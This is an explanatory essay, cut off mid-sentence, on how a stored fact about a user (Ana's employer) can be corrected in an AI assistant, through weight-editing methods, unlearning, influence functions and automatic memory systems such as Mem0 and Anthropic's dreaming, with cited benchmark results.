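Suppose a developer has trained the Norvik fact into the weights of Ana's assistant and must correct it when she moves to Lindholm Hospital. Model editing takes less compute than retraining on everything she has said. An editing program computes a change to a small part of the network, aimed at a single fact, and applies it in seconds.

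### Changing one fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token has an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Attention copies information between tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's state separately. Both add their output to the state before the next layer. Inside the MLP, a matrix of weights $W$ multiplies an input vector $k$ to give $Wk$. Editing methods treat this matrix as a lookup table, in which the key $k$ stands for Ana and the value $Wk$ stands for whatever the model associates with her.

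Editing a fact in the weights starts with choosing a layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To choose a layer, they added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the fact, then restored the clean internal state at one token and one layer at a time to see where the answer came back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name worked best, aside from the top layers, where the model is about to answer anyway. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later found that the results of this test hardly predict which layer is best to edit, and some developers simply try the layers one by one.

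The second step finds a new value, the target vector $v$, for the MLP's output at the last token of "Ana". The program keeps every weight fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only this output until the model completes "Ana works at" with "Lindholm Hospital", including when random text comes before the prompt (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*).

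The third step changes the matrix so that Ana's key gives the target while the outputs for other keys move as little as possible. ROME has an exact formula for this:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

$C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text. The numerator is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same column, $v - Wk$.

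A matrix with four weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose $W$ starts as the matrix that returns its input unchanged, and the formula omits $C$. Ana's key is (2, 1), so her old value is also (2, 1). The target is (2, 6), so the formula adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1) to $W$.

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 6) |
| A subject at right angles to Ana: (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
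| A subject that overlaps with Ana: (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |

The edit moves the overlapping subject four-fifths as far as it moves Ana. The same dependence on overlap causes forgetting in fine-tuning. If the model also stored a job for another person named Ana, the edit would probably change that too.

MEMIT, published later in 2022 by much the same team, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It gives up the exact demand and settles for a compromise between old and new outputs:

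$$L(\hat W)=\lambda\sum_{i}\lVert \hat W k_i - W k_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\lVert \hat W k^{*}_j - v_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers keys $k_i$ whose outputs should stay as they were, and the second covers the keys $k^{*}_j$ of the new facts. This problem also has an exact solution, so the program can change the weights without gradient descent. Gupta and colleagues timed MEMIT at 8.7 seconds per edit on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

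### Whether the model uses the correction

Published tests usually report a success rate near 96% for a single edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that figure to how researchers scored the answers. In a practice called teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only its next prediction. A model that would have got the first word of "Lindholm Hospital" wrong is still given "Lindholm" before it predicts "Hospital". Testers also cut the output to the length of the right answer, so a model that outputs "Lindholm Hospital" and then rambles about Norvik gets full marks.

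The study then used six methods to correct a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on questions it had answered wrongly, and let the edited model write its own answers. The average success rate was 38.5%. ROME reached 58.5%, slightly below a form of restricted fine-tuning at 61.1%. GRACE reached 1.2%, largely because its edited models added false statements after the right answer. With 1,000 edits in a row, the average fell to about 10%.

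In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by adding the word "not" to prompts. For instance, they edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one standard set of facts, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. Editing in the negated statement had nearly the same result as editing in the positive one. A developer who edits in "Ana does not work at Norvik" may therefore make the model more likely to say that she does.

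A language model reads from left to right, so its state at the word "Ana" is the same in "Ana works at" and "Ana does not work at". The edit uses that state as its key, so it makes "Lindholm" a more likely continuation of both. Liu and colleagues found much the same with nine methods and two models. The exception was one of their four datasets, where MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of plain prompts but only 6.2% of negated ones. Small models also handle negation badly without any editing, which may account for part of the effect.

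### Thousands of edits

One customer might need a few dozen corrections a year, but a company that keeps many customers' facts in one model would need hundreds of thousands. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested editing at that scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They then applied the changes chronologically to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

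ROME and MEMIT broke the models within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edited weights separately and uses them when a question seems relevant, avoided the collapse, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to its level before editing. Plain LoRA fine-tuning did better, and Thede and colleagues improved it further by blending each new adapter with the previous one, which kept accuracy stable over all half a million changes. An external store with embedding search beat every method that changed the weights, but took up to twice as long per answer.

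Gupta and colleagues found two causes of the collapse. First, the search for $v$ runs too long. An unedited Llama 3 gives the right answer to a fact it knows with an average probability of 0.49, but after editing with a version of ROME that takes facts in batches, the average was 0.99. Second, each edit makes the edited matrices larger. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, their norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) was more than ten times its original value. The model adds the layers' outputs together, so a few oversized outputs outweigh the rest. After the edits, the five layers that MEMIT changed in Llama 3 supplied about 85% of the total size of all the layers' outputs.

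Their remedy, ENCORE, stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable one and adds a penalty on the size of the change:

$$L_{\text{ENCORE}} = L(\hat W) + \lambda_n \lVert \hat W - W\rVert^2$$

After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 preferred the new answer to the old one in 88.8% of cases, compared with 49.7% when edited with MEMIT, and its scores on six general tests held up. That preference is an easy standard, though, because a model can meet it and still give some other answer.

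Newer methods can handle many more edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *More Edits, More Stable* that the editors that survive long sequences of edits share one component. It keeps a running average of the gradients from all earlier edits, subtracts that average from each new gradient, and divides the result by the running spread. This removes what all the edits have in common and leaves what is specific to the new fact. Performance collapsed when they took the component out. Early edits also made later ones more successful, because the running statistics became more accurate. Their proof that updates stop interfering with one another assumes that the gradients drift less and less, which they could check only indirectly.

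StableEdit, their own method, made 500,000 of the Wikidata changes in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 72.4% on the edited questions, and from 32.7% to 60.4% on questions reworded in the voice of a pirate, a detective or some other character. StableEdit builds on *UltraEdit* (2025), which reports stable performance up to 2 million edits. So writing into weights doesn't inevitably cause the collapse that Thede and colleagues saw with older methods.

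These large runs used scores that match individual tokens, which Ma and colleagues concede may not show whether an edit worked. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) let the models write freely in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. They edited Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion weights, one fact at a time through a dataset of about 3,000 cases and tested it at the end. Their method, GLIME, combines replay of a few past edits, updates at right angles to earlier ones, and training on pairs of good and bad answers to unrelated questions. A multi-hop question, such as "In which city is Ana's employer?", needs two or more facts to answer.

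| Method | Edited question, teacher forcing | Edited question, free answer | Reworded question, free answer | Multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 4.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| WISE | 47.9% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 51.4% | 7.9% |
| GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 18.4% |

The training on unrelated answers mattered most for using a fact. Without it, GLIME still answered 82.6% of the edited questions, but its score on multiple-choice questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. GLIME's replay also requires a list of past edits kept outside the weights.

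### Knock-on errors

The low multi-hop scores show one kind of knock-on error, in which related facts stay the same when they should change. If Ana changes employers, her workplace address and the name of her HR department should change too, but her mother's name and her allergy should not. The RippleEdits benchmark tests both requirements. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher changes the name of the musician Prince's sibling. When asked for the sibling's profession, the model should then give the new sibling's. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded. Its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same.

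One response is to edit the linked facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on 200 questions that chain two to four facts. Its average score is 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best rival method's, and the advantage grows with the length of the chain. But the method starts from a list of which linked facts should change and which should stay, and someone or something would have to draw up that list each time Ana changed jobs.

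The other kind of error changes facts that should have stayed the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 facts, checked against Wikidata, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They then used LoRA fine-tuning to teach four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, false replacements for selected facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. Afterwards they asked each model about facts up to five links away from a replaced fact that it had answered correctly before. Across about 139,000 pairs of a replaced fact and a nearby fact, roughly 36% of the answers became wrong.

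Facts whose answer is also the answer to many other facts were the most likely to break, and changing one of them generally did more damage elsewhere. This contradicts the common expectation that obscure facts are more fragile, but Zhang and colleagues compared only facts the model already knew, which excludes the many obscure facts it never learned. Similar names explain little of the damage, because pairs with nearly identical names broke 63.5% of the time but made up less than 1% of all pairs.

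It is less clear that the errors spread from fact to fact. In one comparison on the 9-billion-weight Qwen 3.5, 93.9% of answers broke one link away and 74.6% still broke five links away. Two facts five links apart have almost nothing to do with each other, so much of the breakage looks like general damage from the training. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 unrelated questions to detect a general collapse, but a set that small can miss a good deal. The results also come from fine-tuning and may not carry over to ROME-style edits.

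Distillation on a small set of popular facts reduced the damage, lowering the average on the 9-billion-weight model from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting randomly chosen facts instead lowered it to 74.7%.

### The old fact underneath

A model edited to say "Lindholm" may still contain the old answer, "Norvik". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for old facts in edited models. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, using a standard set of false replacements such as "Marie Curie discovered krypton". They then trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask keeps some weights and sets the others to zero.

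They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The training rewarded it for making the original answer more probable than the new one, for removing few weights, and for keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then applied it to 1,700 held-out edits about different subjects but with the same ten kinds of relation.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before editing |
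|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask contains no information about these subjects, so the old answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. ROME on Qwen 2.5 is the weakest case because it needed the largest cut and gave the fewest reversals.

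Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times larger than normal. Attention components in later layers then concentrated on this signal, while later MLPs behaved much as they had for the original fact. The mask removed the excess attention. Applying it while ROME was making an edit cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. This fits with Gupta and colleagues' finding that edited layers determine the answer by contributing more strongly than the other layers.

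Suppression would also explain the multi-hop failures, since a question that reaches Ana's employer by another route may bypass the loud signal, leading the model to answer Norvik. Holmov and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. They also did not test AlphaEdit or the newer normalised methods, which keep the edited matrices closer to their original size and might behave differently.

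### Deleting a fact

A hidden "Norvik" does little harm if Ana has merely changed jobs. It matters if she asks the company to delete her employment history. Researchers call the removal of trained-in information unlearning. A common method reverses ordinary training on the text to forget while continuing it on text to keep:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

Minimising this makes the model worse at predicting Ana's old employer while keeping its other abilities steady. Success is hard to judge, because a model can stop outputting a fact that its weights still hold. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test, *TOFU*. They trained a model on facts about 200 invented authors, applied unlearning to some of those authors, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on them. None of the methods they tried came close to matching the comparison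 model.

*Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2025) found that much of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove returns when developers compress the model by rounding its weights. They often round each weight to one of 16 values so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods that also protect general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after this rounding. These methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid harming anything else, so a weight often rounds to the same value as it would have before unlearning. The experiments used small open models and methods from before 2025, and later methods may resist this effect.

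Retraining without the unwanted data is certain to remove it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce the retraining by splitting the data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a piece of data then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. This is practical for small classifiers but expensive for language models, since a company would have to run several at once.

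A developer can get a similar guarantee by training Ana's facts into her own LoRA adapter and never merging it into the shared model. Deleting the adapter file then deletes everything it learned about her, and keeping it separate prevents other customers from finding out where she works by asking the model. To delete one fact and keep the rest, the developer would have to train a new adapter from a list of her other facts.

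### Finding the source of an answer

If Ana asks why her assistant thinks she works at Norvik, the weights can't show her the message it learned this from. Training starts from some initial weights $\theta_0$ and adds up a long series of small steps:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Each weight is the sum of contributions from every training example, and the separate contributions can't be recovered from that sum. The two-weight model in the last section ended at (0.08, −1.04) after learning facts A and B, but nobody could work out A and B from those two numbers. The assistant could say "You told me on 3 March", but it would generate that sentence the same way as any other, with no record to check it against.

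Influence functions try to recover the missing link by calculation. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Imagine giving one training example $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss and letting the model settle into its new best fit. The resulting change in the loss on a test question $q$, per unit of added weight, is

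$$I(z, q) = -\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of how the gradient of the total training loss changes as each weight changes. A large negative value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would have made the model better at $q$. Without $H$, the formula is minus the dot product of two gradients, the same quantity that predicts forgetting.

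The method takes so much computation because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that makes $10^{18}$ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) approximated $H$ with much smaller matrices and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to compute a gradient for every training passage they wanted to rank, so they searched a preselected part of the data. Influence was usually spread over many passages. In larger models, the most influential passages were more often related to the question by theme than by wording.

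A high influence score is evidence about only a narrow kind of cause. The formula measures how the finished model would change if a training example counted slightly more or less in the loss, which can differ from how the model would have turned out without that example. For instance, after training on A and B together, the two-weight model fits both exactly at (2, −2). Its error on A is zero, so the gradient on A is zero, and the formula gives A no influence on anything, including the model's answer to A. Yet a model that started from zero and trained only on B would end at (−0.4, −0.8) and answer −0.8 for A, where the correct answer is 1.

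Real networks never fit so exactly, but they have a version of the same problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, found that the scores agree poorly with the results of retraining a network without the example, but agree well with the results of adjusting the trained network to remove the example's effect while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their original values.

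Even a correct influence score may not lead Ana to the passage she wants. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored a collection of over 160 billion tokens of text for its influence on a model with 8 billion weights. Their method was the best they tested at finding passages that changed the model's predictions, but an old keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. Some of the influential passages only made a type of answer more likely, for instance by using the same names or the same kind of relation. So the passages that taught the model to say "Norvik" might include many about other people who work in insurance.

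OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, matches text and uses no gradients. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds long and unusual stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in several trillion tokens of training text, and shows the matching documents within seconds. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but the developers warn against concluding that the model produced them because of that document. The same sentence may occur in many places, and the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase that an exact search can't find.

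For Ana's assistant, such a search would work only if the developer had kept the training text that included her March message. It would also fail after an edit, because ROME and MEMIT write "Lindholm" into the matrix without using a training document. The search would find no record of her working there, and might still return the message about Norvik.

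## Who keeps an external memory store up to date

In an external store, one command can replace "Norvik" with "Lindholm Hospital" in Ana's record without any risk to the model's French grammar. But a person or program has to notice that she has changed jobs, find the record and give the command. Cai and colleagues were referring to this work when they complained that databases depend on manual updates. People and software now share it in five main ways.

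| Who decides on a change | What the decision is based on | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A person | What the person knows | The person, in time |
| Fixed rules | Dates, sizes and counts | The engineer who writes and revises the rules |
| A model, as each message arrives | The new fact and similar stored records | The operator, in model calls for every exchange |
| A model trained for this job | The same | The developer, in training, and then the operator |
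| A model working between sessions | Past transcripts and the whole store | The operator, in large batches of model calls |

### Editing by hand

The simplest store is a text file that people write. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, copies files named CLAUDE.md into the context window before it starts work. Developers use these files for standing instructions, such as which command runs a project's tests. No model interprets the text before it is stored, so the agent reads exactly what the person wrote.

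Files like this become inaccurate when people neglect to update them. In September Ana would have to remember that her assistant keeps a file about her, then correct every line that depended on her old job, including her starting time and her HR contact.

Agents also waste effort when nobody writes down what they learn. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 sessions in which agents worked on an open-source programming toolkit, and found 68 facts that agents had rediscovered on separate tasks. In 59 sessions, agents worked out the same requirement about a missing compiled package. One line in a shared file might have saved most of that effort. Dosu, which published the analysis, sells software for storing such findings.

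### Fixed rules

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) lists the usual rules for limiting a store's size. Software can delete the oldest records first, cap the number of tokens, or delete the lowest-scoring records, for instance using a score that falls as a record ages. Other rules settle contradictions by giving one record precedence over another or marking one as invalid.

These rules take almost no compute to run, and they can't misread a sentence because they don't interpret text. For the same reason, any rule based on age alone would delete the record of Ana's peanut allergy along with the Norvik door code.

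Hu and colleagues liken hand-designed memory to expert systems, programs popular in the 1970s and 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. Engineers had to foresee each situation and write a rule for it, and large sets of rules became hard to extend because a new rule could conflict with older ones. Similarly, if an engineer never imagined a user with two employers, a hand-designed memory will have no rule for that case. The comparison fits a memory's rules better than its contents, because engineers also entered an expert system's knowledge by hand, whereas an agent's store can fill up automatically from conversations.

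### A model that decides as messages arrive

Mem0, a memory system that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, gives the decision to a language model. After each exchange, a model extracts any facts worth keeping. For each fact, software uses embeddings to find the most similar records in the store. A model then reads the new fact beside those records and chooses one of four operations: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP, which leaves the store unchanged. Ana's messages might lead to these choices:

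| Ana's message | Closest stored record | Operation | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm allergic to peanuts | None | ADD | Ana is allergic to peanuts |
| I've joined the claims team | Ana works at Norvik | UPDATE | Ana works at Norvik, on the claims team |
| I'm at Norvik until six | Ana works at Norvik, on the claims team | NOOP | Unchanged |
| I start at Lindholm on Monday | Ana works at Norvik, on the claims team | DELETE, then ADD | Ana works at Lindholm |

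The model knows, without a hand-written rule about employers, that people usually have one main job and that starting a new one tends to end the old one. But the last row also shows how a reasonable choice can go wrong. If Ana sends that message on a Thursday, a letter she asks for on Friday will name the wrong employer. If she is keeping a Saturday shift at Norvik, the deletion is wrong.

The search for similar records before the decision can also fail. If it misses the Norvik record, the model detects no conflict and adds Lindholm as a second employer. A better model wouldn't help, because it can't correct a record the search didn't return.

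Even a model that chose correctly 99% of the time would make about ten mistakes in a thousand decisions. Wrong deletions are harder for a person to notice later than wrong additions, because the deleted entry is gone unless the store keeps old versions.

This care requires extra model calls, which the operator pays for. Ana's forty-message session contains about twenty exchanges, so the model runs at least twenty times to find perhaps three facts worth keeping, then again for each fact. The operator pays for these calls even if nobody ever asks about those facts. Ordinary products have still adopted this approach. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary in its Claude assistant's memory with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations.

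### Training the manager

Mem0's model follows written instructions about when to use each operation. Yan and colleagues replaced some of those instructions with reinforcement learning in a 2025 system called Memory-R1, whose memory manager has the same four operations. After the manager edits the store, another model uses the result to answer a question about the conversation, and the manager receives a reward if the answer is correct.

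In the paper's example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treats the second message as contradicting the first and deletes the record of Buddy. The trained manager writes one record with both dogs.

This method needs no labels for individual edits, but it needs questions with known answers. Ana's conversations have none, so the developer has to train on other people's conversations or invented ones and hope that what the manager learns carries over to hers. The reward also depends only on what the questions cover. If no training question concerned an allergy, a manager that discarded all information about allergies would earn the same reward. And the engineers still chose the four operations, so the manager would have to fit "Norvik until Sunday, Lindholm from Monday" into the text of an ordinary update.

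### What newer models write without a manager

General-purpose models have also become better at keeping notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes several memory experiments with Claude models. One used Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark in which an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, the agent receives the correct answer and can write notes. The next question begins in a new session, and only the notes carry over.

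机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the experiments, compares the notes successive models wrote. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to work from a wrong answer through to a tested rule. Most of its entries gave a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and warnings about pitfalls it had met.

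Notes raised Opus 5's average score from 0.564 to about 0.82 and Opus 5.5's from 0.655 to 0.838, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The newer model gained less because its score without notes was already higher.

Anthropic also tested how much instruction the models needed. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in fewer than half of its attempts. According to 机器之心, its score almost doubled when the researchers told it to read the notes first and to test its guesses explicitly. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times in ten without any reminder. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to know that the folder existed. When the researchers told these two models to record only their failures, they lost most of the benefit of having notes.

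A hand-written rule helped a weaker model but hurt two stronger ones. The result comes from one benchmark and a few particular rules, but it supports Hu and colleagues' comparison, since the careful instructions engineers wrote for last year's model may now be holding back this year's.

A second experiment used the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player tries to win eight badges. Each model had a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met. The much newer Fable 5 had four badges and ten files, nine of them in two folders and one, global.md, at the top level. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, also gives the total as ten.

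Sonnet 3.7's notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down its current goal, plans for coming battles, routes, and rules it had worked out. It left out its money and position, which the screen shows anyway.

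The two models differ in far more than their notes, so the experiment can't show how much of Fable 5's lead came from keeping fewer files. It would be fairer to run the same model with each set of notes.

One of Fable 5's rules also looks doubtful. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then recorded this as a working method, to be used after three failures. But catching a creature in this game depends on chance, so the success may have been luck.

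### Dreaming

A model that takes notes during a session has to judge what matters before it knows what will happen next. Researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley proposed using the idle time between sessions to reorganise the information available to a model, and called this sleep-time compute. Anthropic and OpenAI now call this kind of process dreaming.

Anthropic launched its version, called dreaming, in May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns, and rewrites the notes. It can find recurring mistakes that are not apparent from any single session. The operator chooses whether changes take effect automatically or wait for a person's approval. According to workshop notes from A2X, a coordinating program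 starts one agent for each past session. Each agent checks facts and adds dates and identifiers, and the system then merges duplicates and tidies the files.

At launch, one run could take about 100 transcripts, or roughly three months of Ana's daily sessions. She wouldn't have to wait while it ran, but the operator would pay for a model to read all the transcripts. Operators can choose a cheaper model, such as Sonnet 4.6, but that model filled its own notes with untested guesses.

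Dreaming also leaves a gap between runs. If Ana mentions Lindholm in the morning and the process runs at night, her afternoon letters depend on the notes the agent took during the session. Anthropic therefore presents dreaming as an addition to ordinary note-taking. It also reports that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have finished at most about a sixth of those tasks before. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that agents already finish more often than not.

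A clearer case comes from the *Pokémon* experiment. To pass Mount Moon, the player enters a cave on the west side and leaves on the east. A one-way drop near the entrance leads back to the road the player came by. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that it was east of the mountain. On leaving the building, Claude wrote that it had already passed Mount Moon, then fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west and didn't correct the false note.

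The researchers ran dreaming on the folder containing the error. Claude compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked back to Mount Moon and reached the next city. In the run with the wrong note, it fell back three times, wrote that it should stop looping, and retreated to an earlier town without ever reaching the city.

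The researchers already knew this folder held a mistake, so the case shows that dreaming can repair a wrong note, but not how often it does so or how often it spoils a correct one. It also shows why an agent should keep its transcripts. Lorica advises companies to favour verified fixes over conversation histories when deciding what to store, but here the history was the only evidence that the note was wrong. Dreaming also can't catch an error in the transcript itself, such as Ana giving the wrong starting date, because the note and the transcript will agree.

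### Building a map of the notes

Anthropic also used dreaming to build wikis, sets of linked pages that summarise a body of documents by topic. The main test used about 350,000 files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. In up to 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 read files, wrote and merged pages, and checked claims against the originals. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the files and measured the share of the grading criteria that the answers met.

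With only the wiki, the score rose from 13% after two sessions of dreaming to 48% after 128. Searching the original files without the wiki scored 53%. Using both scored 61% and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The test had only 25 questions, so the eight-point lead over plain search might shrink or grow on another set.

The wiki saves tokens overall only if people ask enough questions to offset the tokens used to build it. Suppose that each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, an invented figure. At a saving of 20,000 tokens a question, the wiki would break even after 6,400 questions, or later if the documents changed and the agents had to revise it. People who ask a few questions a month would do better with search alone, unless the extra accuracy mattered a great deal.

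Results also varied with the type of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several files, agents that consulted a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents with search alone. In another legal task, where a single file often contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In a third, agents turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, so the wiki would have taken longer to read than the documents.

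Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, doubts that such upkeep is worth doing. He reports that agents searching their own raw logs beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing over the logs for strong models. On this view, the model should summarise only when someone asks a question, because it doesn't know what to look for until then. Kumar published this on the blog of Hatchery, an AI company with its own products to promote.

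His result fits Anthropic's finding for answers found in a single file, but it is harder to reconcile with the merger questions, where the facts lay in several files. Keeping raw logs also postpones the work of updating until the agent searches them. Each time Ana asks for a letter, the agent will find her messages about both employers and have to work out which employer is current.

### Errors that automatic writing adds

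A neglected file usually holds statements that were once true, but automatic writing can also add statements that were never true and put today's date on them. Dolezal checked the pages that Dosu had saved from agents' findings and found that they linked failures to their fixes correctly, but some contained wrong file paths and one made a claim that its citation didn't support. The unsupported claim is especially awkward because a reader who sees a citation may not check the claim.

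Agents can also overwrite one another's work. In another of Anthropic's legal tests, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time, overwriting each other's entries and leaving out clauses. A brief written from the resulting wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on the same store without overwriting each other, but the wiki builders may not have used that product.

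The researchers then had Claude study the failures, rewrite the instructions for building the wiki, and build it again. In the new version, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the brief covered more of the facts. A model improved the rules that people would otherwise have written. But it relied on a grading list that showed where the first wiki had failed, and a law firm preparing a real merger has no such list.

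The harm an error does also depends on where it is stored. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory file, whichever limit it reaches first, into every session. A wrong line there affects all later work, while a wrong line in another file does harm only when the agent opens that file. Dreaming moves details out of the automatic memory file to keep it short, so one bad rewrite can put a mistake into every session.

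### What people still do by hand

Cai and colleagues' complaint no longer applies to an agent's everyday notes, because Mem0, Claude's memory and dreaming all update records automatically. Anthropic says that Netflix's agents now carry people's corrections from one session to the next, whereas staff used to update prompts by hand. This shows that Netflix uses the feature, but not how accurate the stored corrections are.

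People still write standing instructions, often for good reason. A rule that an agent must never touch the production database should come from someone with the authority to make it, and an agent that could edit the rule could also weaken it. Manual upkeep is also a safeguard for Lindholm's own staff records, where a named person has to answer for each entry.

Undoing mistakes also remains largely manual. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites Ding and colleagues' finding that research on agents focuses more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. Newer products have begun to add tools for correcting memories. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a stored memory creates a permanent version, so an operator can inspect or restore the earlier text. People can also edit memories directly. Both methods require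 someone to notice the error first.

Having a person approve dreaming's changes in advance would catch some errors, but it would bring back the labour that automation was meant to save. Ana could tell immediately that a note about her employer was wrong, while an engineer at the company that runs her assistant would have to read through her messages to find out.

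## What goes wrong when a stored fact changes

Suppose in September the software saves a note about Ana's job at Lindholm but leaves the Norvik note in place. Her next letter will name the right employer only if the search returns the new note and the reader uses it instead of the old one.

### Why similarity can't tell old from new

To write the letter, the assistant searches its store for "Where does Ana work now?" In the first section's example, Norvik ranked only slightly above Lindholm, but the gap can be wider. With invented embeddings of three numbers, let the question be (1, 1, 0). The old note, "Ana works at Norvik", is (1, 1, 0.1), and the new one, "Ana's first shift at Lindholm is on Monday", is (1, 0.6, 0.4). The cosine similarities are

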